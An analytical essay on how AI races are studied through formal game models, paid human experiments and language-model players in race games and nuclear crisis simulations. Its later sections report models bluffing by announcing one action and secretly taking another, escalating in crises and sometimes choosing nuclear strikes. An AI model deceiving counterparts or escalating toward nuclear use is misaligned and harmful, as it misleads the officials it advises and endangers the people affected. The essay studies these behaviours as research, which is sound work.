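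Thousands of independent runs would still measure only how often something happens in the game. Almost every finished game of Monopoly ends with all but one of the players bankrupt, but playing more games would not provide evidence about the property market. Likewise, a 44th game of Intelligence Rising with the same rules and facilitators would add very little. A game with a different technology tree, a facilitator who had no part in designing it, and players who had never read about AI races would be more informative. If those players also broke their agreements, the case that people in this position tend to do so would be much stronger.

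## What formal game models of an AI race prove

The result of a formal game model is a deduction, so anyone who repeats it gets the same answer, and one run is enough. The model has no facilitators whose rulings could shape the result and no participants acting out what they have read. The deduction does not show whether real states and companies resemble the players in the model.

### Cutting corners to win

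*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's safe AI as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

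When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, because that is the highest chance that its AI would be safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the follower gains nothing by undercutting, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

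Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The leader's safety level is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, and the risk falls to 50 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, there is no risk. The follower never wins in these cases, but its hostility still determines how dangerous the winner's AI is.

### More teams and more information

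To work out the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more to the result than cutting corners does. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
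| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams increases the danger, and giving them more information usually does too. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever a rival is close behind, but if each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

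According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases the more the teams know, but its formulas contain exceptions. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when everything is public. More teams can also make a race safer. When teams know only their own capabilities, μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because a weak team is less likely to come first against more rivals.

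The result about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption. A better score only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.2 ahead on score wins about 77 per cent of the time. As decisiveness rises without limit, the better score always wins and the earlier model's results return. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer because the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead outweighs the harm of discovering that the two are close.

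So whether knowing more about each other's AI would help the United States and China depends partly on how much luck there is in AI research. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and illustrate the model with Cold War cases instead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans could not check, privately believed that they were far behind, and built missiles quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the model, but the cases don't test it, because the researchers picked them all and used only one for each combination of information and gap between rivals.

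### One number that changes the game

The teams in Armstrong's model always race and choose only how carefully to do it. States might also choose not to race. Suppose two states can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If any race ends in disaster with probability p, and a disaster is worth 0 to both, then every payoff that involves a race is multiplied by 1 − p.

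| What happens | A state's payoff | p = 10% | p = 25% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4(1 − p) | 3.6 | 3 | 2.4 |
| It slows down alone | 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 2(1 − p) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

If the other state races, racing is always better than slowing down. If the other state slows down, racing is better only when 4(1 − p) is more than 3, or p is below 25 per cent. Below that point the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both states to race. Above it the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each state does best by doing what the other does, so both slowing down and both racing are equilibria.

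*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives a general rule for the crossover, which depends only on the ratio of the loss from a disaster to the gain from winning, both measured against mutual restraint. In the table, mutual restraint gives each state 3, winning adds 1 and a disaster takes away 3. The ratio is therefore 3, and the crossover is at 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. With a ratio of 9 the crossover is at 10 per cent, and with a ratio of 99 it is at 1 per cent.

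How bad it would be to lose the race has no effect on the crossover, even though people who call the race a Prisoner's Dilemma usually do so on the grounds that losing to China would be terrible. It does affect how confident each state must be that the other will slow down. At a disaster risk of 40 per cent, a state in the example should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being left behind were worth 0 instead of 1, it would have to be more than 67 per cent sure. The confidence required also rises as the risk falls towards the crossover. With the original payoffs, it is 78 per cent at a risk of 30 per cent, and just above 25 per cent each state would need to be almost certain of the other. A small increase in risk can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt without making cooperation much more likely.

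Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with different assumptions. In their model, the country that gets AGI first receives A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. When only one accelerates, the cautious country still has a chance x of coming first. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Even a large prize is therefore not a strong reason to accelerate if accelerating barely changes the chance of winning. If the gain from accelerating is more than c, the countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is less, they have a coordination problem with two equilibria. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating gains a country only 0.2 × 60 = 12, so a shared loss of 13 is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

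### Models that make room for restraint

In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In response, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They argue that, if so, a rival would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. They add that a system able to defeat any army would be a mortal danger to the United States if it escaped control, and that if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overthrow American democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a Stag Hunt, and that the United States and its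 rival can cooperate if they can check on each other.

This conclusion depends more on the assumption that states care most about survival than on the size of the dangers. If a state wants only to be secure, winning the race is worth no more to it than mutual restraint. The 4 in the table then becomes a 3, and any risk of disaster above zero produces a Stag Hunt. Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both countries to prefer restraint. But a state that also wants dominance, and has the payoffs in the table, would still race at a 10 per cent risk of disaster, which few people would call negligible.

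They also argue that verification need not be close to perfect. In their own payoff table, mutual cooperation is worth 10, mutual defection 1, exploiting the other side 2 and being exploited 0. With those numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. But they chose the 10 themselves. If it were 2.5, the game would still be a trust dilemma, and the state would have to be more than 67 per cent sure. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first. Read in the usual order, it makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other side does, and there is no dilemma.)

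*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which more of the numbers can vary. Two states each choose to pause, with a safety level of 1, or to race, with a safety level of 0.85. Roussel and colleagues estimated the 15 per cent risk from racing using surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on the leader's head start, the winner's advantage, how loosely capability determines who wins, and C, the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and C can be greater than 1.

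Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and capability matters a lot. According to the paper's formulas, racing is the only equilibrium until C reaches about 1.6. From 1.6 to 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. If luck matters twice as much, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

A head start makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because the laggard has more to gain from racing. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the pause is stable only when C is above 3.6. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races alone. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a longer lead makes a race between two fully informed teams safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses a race over time and includes hostility between the rivals. If they are only moderately hostile,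 or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C. They infer that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes suggest growing concern about losing control of AI. The inference holds only if the other quantities stay the same, but the perceived prize may also be growing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view, reported in September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

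*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) replaces the single decision with a continuous-time race between two companies. Each company sets its speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of the safety research. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety research does.

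A company that slows down gives up some of its own growth, but it loses less overall if its rival slows down too, because the rival's growth then hurts it less. The outcome therefore depends on two thresholds for the risk of disaster. Below the lower threshold, the risk doesn't justify even the smaller loss from slowing down together, so both companies race. Above the higher one, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never does, so the only equilibrium is for both to slow down. Between the thresholds, both racing and both slowing down are equilibria.

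If a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety research advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed, the thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. One of the paper's illustrations sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, giving thresholds of 0.5 and 1. If time is measured in years and the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, these correspond to annual disaster risks of 39 and 63 per cent. If safety research advanced at 90 per cent of top speed instead, the thresholds would fall to annual risks of about 10 and 18 per cent. Faster safety research would therefore make restraint easier to sustain, because the companies would have to give up less growth to stay safe.

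Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a lead before its rival responds. Between the two thresholds, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival can respond is short enough. With the numbers above, the paper's discount rate and an annual disaster risk of 50 per cent, its formula gives a maximum delay of about ten weeks. At a risk of 59 per cent, the maximum is about seven months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies, as METR has done, could shorten the delay.

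Two months earlier, the same two economists had shown that faster detection can also do harm, which someone who had read only the September paper would not expect. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a company that stops cannot start again, and that each company suspects its rival might be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, racing forever and stopping immediately can both be equilibria. Somewhat faster detection then tempts each company to wait until it sees the other stop, and the equilibrium in which both stop immediately can disappear. That equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

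### What a proof adds

Once the payoffs are fixed, no later event could refute the 25 per cent crossover in the table. A result like this can show that an argument is invalid. In the model, how bad losing would be cannot by itself make racing the better choice against a rival that has slowed down. So even if losing would be a catastrophe, it does not follow that the United States must race whatever China does. Someone could still argue that China will not slow down, but that would need evidence about China.

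Equations also expose assumptions that are easy to miss in prose. Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt in development. In their equations, however, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and gains the winner's advantage. They describe a second variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the equations contain no outcome in which nobody builds it. The variable measures how much luck affects who wins, much as decisiveness does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

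A threshold can also make a practical question easier to answer. In the example, a government only needs to know whether the risk of disaster is above or below 25 per cent, not the exact figure. Researchers can also use the game models to decide what to measure. AI companies, at least, have records of how long they use new AI models internally before releasing them. Researchers could also study how much faster a laboratory moves when it skips safety work, which would help them estimate x in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

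### What the models leave out

The payoffs are the hardest inputs to measure, because nobody can observe how many times worse than victory a government considers human extinction to be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a ratio of nine "pretty conservative" and concludes from it that an agreement is possible at a disaster risk of 10 per cent. A commenter replied that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly might be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make winning much more attractive. The post's author doubted that government officials think about this, but agreed that the heads of AI companies might. Improving the model can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what particular people want.

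Most of these models also give both sides the same estimate of the risk. Suppose instead that Washington puts it at 15 per cent and Beijing at 35, and each knows the other's estimate. With the payoffs in the table, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Beijing would prefer that both slow down, but it would predict Washington's choice and race too, so the more optimistic government would determine the outcome for both.

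Governments are not single rational actors. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president is also playing a game against the other party, with an election every four years, and that this can favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason about races as the models assume. People who are good at deducing equilibria are not necessarily good at forecasting real conflicts. It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right and the game is a Stag Hunt, the United States could do best by slowing down, and the main danger would be that it provokes a race by acting as though one had already begun.

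Models that let states choose only between racing and pausing leave out bargaining, spying, sabotage and alliances. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one of the missing options, a deal in which the leader shares other technical knowledge in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a dangerous technology. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is moderate. In a model without this option, the same two states might appear bound to race. Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one country is certain to develop AGI, which rules out a lasting ban.

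Like Gan's model, a Stag Hunt does not determine which of its two equilibria occurs. A proof that a mutual pause is stable shows that two states already in one would have no reason to leave it, but not how they would get there from a race. In the example, the state that slowed down first would halve its payoff until the other followed. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is careful about this and says that it makes no claim about politics or personalities. Other papers are quicker to infer that a stable pause is likely.

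### Credible worlds and fables

Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how such unrealistic models can teach anybody about the world. Sugden (2000), in *Credible worlds*, argues that a theoretical model is an imaginary world that the modeller has built, rather than a simplified picture of reality. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Two kinds of counter stand for two groups of people, and a counter moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even when the rule allows every counter to stay in a local minority, the board usually ends up sharply segregated. According to Sugden, people learn about real cities from this model by induction, much as they might draw conclusions about one city from another. The inference is stronger the more easily the imaginary world could have been real.

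The proof therefore establishes only what happens in the model's imaginary world. Applying the result to Washington and Beijing takes an ordinary inference, which can fail. Consistency is not enough to support that inference, just as it isn't enough for a scenario. *Introduction on Modeling* quotes Sugden's requirement that a model's assumptions must also "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world". It is believable that precautions slow a team down and that a close rival tempts it to take fewer, but much less believable that a team knows its exact lead and adjusts its precautions to match.

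Sugden's later paper *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* compares this view with two others. One holds that a model isolates the tendency of a single cause, as a laboratory experiment does by keeping out disturbances. Enmity is a good candidate for such a cause in AI races, since it makes teams less careful both in the original model and in the version with luck. The effect of information changes direction when luck matters more, so information is a poor candidate.

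The other view is that modelling explores concepts, which may later help people build explanatory theories. The debate over whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt partly does this, since it clarifies what people mean when they say that nobody can risk stopping. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, discusses models that study relations between concepts without drawing conclusions about facts or policy. This defence isn't available to most papers on AI races, because they end with advice to governments.

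The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein is more sceptical. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006), he compares models to fables. A fable is obviously untrue and leaves out nearly everything, yet someone who has heard it may later recognise a similar situation and think about it more clearly. He does not expect models to produce predictions or practical advice. On this view, a government should not expect a model to identify the exact crossover between a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt.

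Rubinstein is probably right about the numbers, since none of the thresholds in these papers is a measurement and most change a lot when one input changes. But a modeller can check whether a result still holds in a model built differently, whereas the author of a fable can choose any moral. In several models, a higher shared risk of disaster makes restraint easier to sustain. This holds when states choose once between two options, when luck helps to decide the winner, and when companies adjust their speed continuously. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The finding about shared risk deserves more confidence than any claim that sharing information makes a race safer or more dangerous.

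Those models all still rest on the premise that both sides regard the danger as shared. An American leader might instead believe that an AI built in the United States has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and one built in China a 50 per cent chance. With the payoffs in the table and an even chance of winning if both race, the United States would get 3.6 from racing and 3 from slowing down if China slows down, or 1.4 from racing and 0.5 from slowing down if China races. For that leader, evidence that Chinese AI was even more dangerous would make slowing down alone look worse.

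## Experiments with human and language-model players

Formal models of a race rely on assumptions about how the players will choose, and experimenters can test these by paying people to play one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports results from 340 people who completed such a race online.

### A race for two pounds

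Each participant received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They played in pairs, as two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. If both chose Safe, each got 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

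The drawback of choosing Unsafe was that the winner could suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything earned in it. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. The winner's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, so a winner who chose it half the time in the 60 per cent version had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

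The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and people's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. The researchers then added the 10 per cent version, in which players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. But 69 per cent of the players in that version were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. An analysis that allowed for nationality, other personal characteristics and the pairing of players found no reliable difference.

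After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had just done so. A player who chose Unsafe 45 per cent of the time after a rival's Safe move would therefore choose it 66 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one. Some of this difference may arise because certain pairs chose Unsafe more often throughout. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the odds were only 1.3 to 1.8 times higher, depending on the player's own last move. Still, people also tend to copy their opponents in laboratory versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

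The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind chose it more often. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. This pattern could hide a real effect of falling behind, because players who habitually choose Unsafe tend to get ahead. Giving one player in each pair a head start at random would help to separate the effect of position from players' habits.

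The rules also encourage trailing players to choose Unsafe. Players who are behind get the higher pay immediately and can suffer a setback only if they catch up. A real company that cut corners could cause a disaster even if it came second. The experiment also does not test how people behave when they share the danger, because a disaster hurts only the winner, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it hurts every team.

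### What the evolutionary model adds

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model to explain why people might play this way. It simulates a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more, and occasionally switch at random. Players can use four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

Always playing Safe does badly in the model because a rival who opens with Unsafe and then copies the other player's moves will finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent version, one Unsafe move in a nine-round race carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the best strategy is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, this leaves the player half a step behind for the rest of the race, so the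 player loses but avoids the risk of a setback. Few people would recommend this strategy to an AI company, and the result follows entirely from the rule that only winners can suffer a setback.

When its simulated players strongly favour successful strategies, the model predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent Unsafe play in the three versions. People played Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. The researchers could match the data better by making the simulated players copy successful strategies only weakly and switch strategies at random more often. They also chose the four strategies after seeing how people had played. The model is therefore a possible explanation that a new experiment would have to test.

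### Small stakes and ordinary players

If both players in the 90 per cent version always chose Unsafe, each would earn about 7 units (14 pence) on average, compared with 59 units (£1.18) if both always chose Safe. A pound may be enough to make people think about the rules, but their choices over a pound cannot show how they would weigh a risk to their country. The participants also didn't have to answer to advisers, voters or generals, and couldn't talk to their rival.

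The tendency to match a rival's last move is more likely to hold outside the laboratory than the 56 per cent rate of Unsafe play. Matching is common across many kinds of games, and a government could do it for the same reason players do, fear of being exploited. The 56 per cent rate depends on the payoffs, the length of the race and who signed up, so it is almost no guide to how often an AI company would cut corners.

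### Language models in the same race

A language-model player is an AI language model that takes a person's place in a wargame or experiment. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) put seven models into the same race, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The small model GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

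The models' play was also less varied than people's. A computer program sorted the players' records of the first five rounds into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, but three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since 52 per cent of its records fit none of the patterns.

Part of this difference comes from comparing 340 different people with 60 records from each model. One person who played the game 60 times would probably look repetitive too. The range across all seven models is a fairer measure of their variety, and it is wide. However, a researcher who fills a game with copies of one model will get only that model's tendencies.

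An average can also hide a sensible rule, as it does for Claude Opus 5, which chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was high. When both players choose Unsafe in the 10 per cent version, each earns about 61 units, slightly more than the 59 each earns when both choose Safe. In the 90 per cent version, mutual Unsafe play earns far less. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 therefore played in nearly the most profitable way, while people hardly distinguished between the versions. Because the model played better than most of the participants, it is a poor substitute for them.

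Pham and colleagues warn that a model can make plausible moves without following the game. When they tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. They did not test Claude Opus 5 in this way, so the result is little evidence about that model. The human experiment excluded 27 people who failed a comprehension test five times, and it would be reasonable to hold every model to the same standard.

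They also ran the game with three, four and five players, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added, though one might expect this from Armstrong and colleagues' result that more teams usually means more danger. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. With no personality specified, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent). When the researchers described the company executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe more often when leading, probably because the copies that had played Unsafe most often were now in the lead.

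### How the description changes the choice

A model can play the same game very differently depending on how the researcher describes it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 two-player scenarios that GPT-5.1 had written from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister and a rival must each decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Overall, in 61 per cent of cases, the models made the choice that was best for both sides combined.

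In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, models cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium, which is to defect, about 91 per cent of the time. Keeping the story and adding the numerical payoffs cut the rate of socially best choices by about 11 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, where each side wants the other to back down and the worst outcome is that neither does.

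A researcher could therefore use mathematically the same game to report either that language models nearly always race or that they hold back about half the time. Neither figure is the models' true tendency. The story version is probably closer to what an official would type, which makes it more useful for learning how a model would advise one.

Promises could make outcomes worse. In Chicken, neither side backed down in 6 per cent of cases. This rose to 26 per cent when the models could exchange messages first, and to 38 per cent with binding contracts. Models often stood firm when told that the other side would give way. The researchers added these arrangements by changing the prompt, so the result concerns how models react to being told about a contract and is not a reason to avoid contracts between governments.

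### Language models in crises

Researchers began to test language models in simulated military crises in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early study in which Rivera and colleagues had models play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The models escalated early on, and none de-escalated over a game. Those models are now long out of date, so the study helps explain why people began to worry but is weaker evidence of how current models behave.

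In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models often bluffed, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model ever made a concession or withdrew, which may be partly because the scoring gave every game a winner and a loser.

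Deadlines seemed to affect the results a great deal. Against other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The samples are small, and the crises with deadlines also differed from the others in other ways. Even so, a tester who had used only open-ended crises could have called GPT-5.2 passive and missed how aggressive it became when it was about to lose.

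Such games are direct evidence of how language models behave, because the models themselves are being studied. A defence ministry that plans to use a model to draft options can learn from these games whether or not the model acts like a president. But it needs to test the version it will use, with the same instructions, documents and tools, since any of these could change the result.

### Predicting what people would do

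Using a language model to predict human leaders requires evidence that it chooses as they do. Payne reports that in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. More recent comparisons have mostly used people who are easier to recruit than experts.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as American MBA students who had played four crisis simulations, including one about Taiwan. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second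 round. The study does not show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first, so even 54 per cent is hard to judge.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had more success with a simpler task. They tested whether GPT-4o could predict how people's decisions would shift when a foreign-policy problem was changed, for example by describing a choice in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. They gave the model profiles of real participants and had it play them alone and in groups, then compared the results with those of experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. The model correctly predicted whether the change had an effect in all three experiments on individuals. The simulated groups shifted in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons, though random guessing would do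 at least that well about 11 per cent of the time.

The model was much worse at predicting who would respond. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of experiment and personal characteristic. People differed significantly in six of these and the model in 11, but none of the six was among the 11. Pham and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models to be more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played. Telling a model to act like a bold leader may therefore exaggerate how such a leader would behave.

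The answers may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. The model came out two years after the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues, and the effect of describing a choice as a loss has been in psychology textbooks for decades. Results from the AI race game were not published until July 2026, so the models that played it in August are unlikely to have been trained on them. Most of those models matched people poorly. The tasks and models were different, but it would be wise to validate models on human results that cannot have been in their training data.

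Payne reports that the models' behaviour supports Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment and Herman Kahn's about escalation. Models trained on Schelling and Kahn, or on text that quotes them, might behave as those ideas predict whether or not governments do. Payne argues that simulations need to be calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is more modest and does not claim that models directly mirror human decision-makers or states.

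### Cheap ideas

None of this matters much to someone who only wants ideas. If a model playing China finds a loophole in a draft treaty, a lawyer can check the loophole whether or not Chinese officials think like the model. Language models are a much cheaper source of the surprises that Schelling valued in wargames than human players are. A treaty drafter could have a model play the other side every evening and revise the text each morning. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers simulate many possible experiments and then run the most promising ones with people.

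But models have blind spots too. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models they studied mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk, and did little adversarial reasoning. Such a model might overlook ways a determined cheat would break an agreement, so the drafter should explicitly ask for these. Somebody also has to sort the good ideas from the bad, which can mean a lot of reading, since Payne's 21 games alone produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

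### What thousands of runs can fix

Researchers can easily put the same question to a model thousands of times, but they can't easily repeat a wargame with people that often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons, asking every version of every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Researchers who ask each question only once could therefore easily mistake a chance answer for a tendency.

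Repetition also makes it practical to change one detail at a time. Jensen and colleagues kept the escalation scenarios the same but changed the country the model advised. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. A comparable experiment with people would need hundreds of groups. The two countries' real nuclear policies differ, so calling the difference a bias would require further evidence.

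Running each scenario more times reduces the error from seeing only some of the answers a model might give, but not the error from having a limited set of scenarios. Suppose the rate at which a model chooses a nuclear option has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across scenarios. With 76 escalation scenarios, its average rate would have a margin of error of about 7 points, even if the researchers ran each one a million times. They could cut that to less than 1 point by writing 7,600 scenarios.

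Even a set of 7,600 scenarios would reflect any viewpoint its writers shared. Two people wrote all 151 scenarios in the benchmark, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their national and institutional viewpoint may have shaped what they covered. Adding more models is only a partial remedy, because companies train their models on much of the same text. If every model learned from the same books that arms races are hard to stop, their agreement is weak evidence that this is true.

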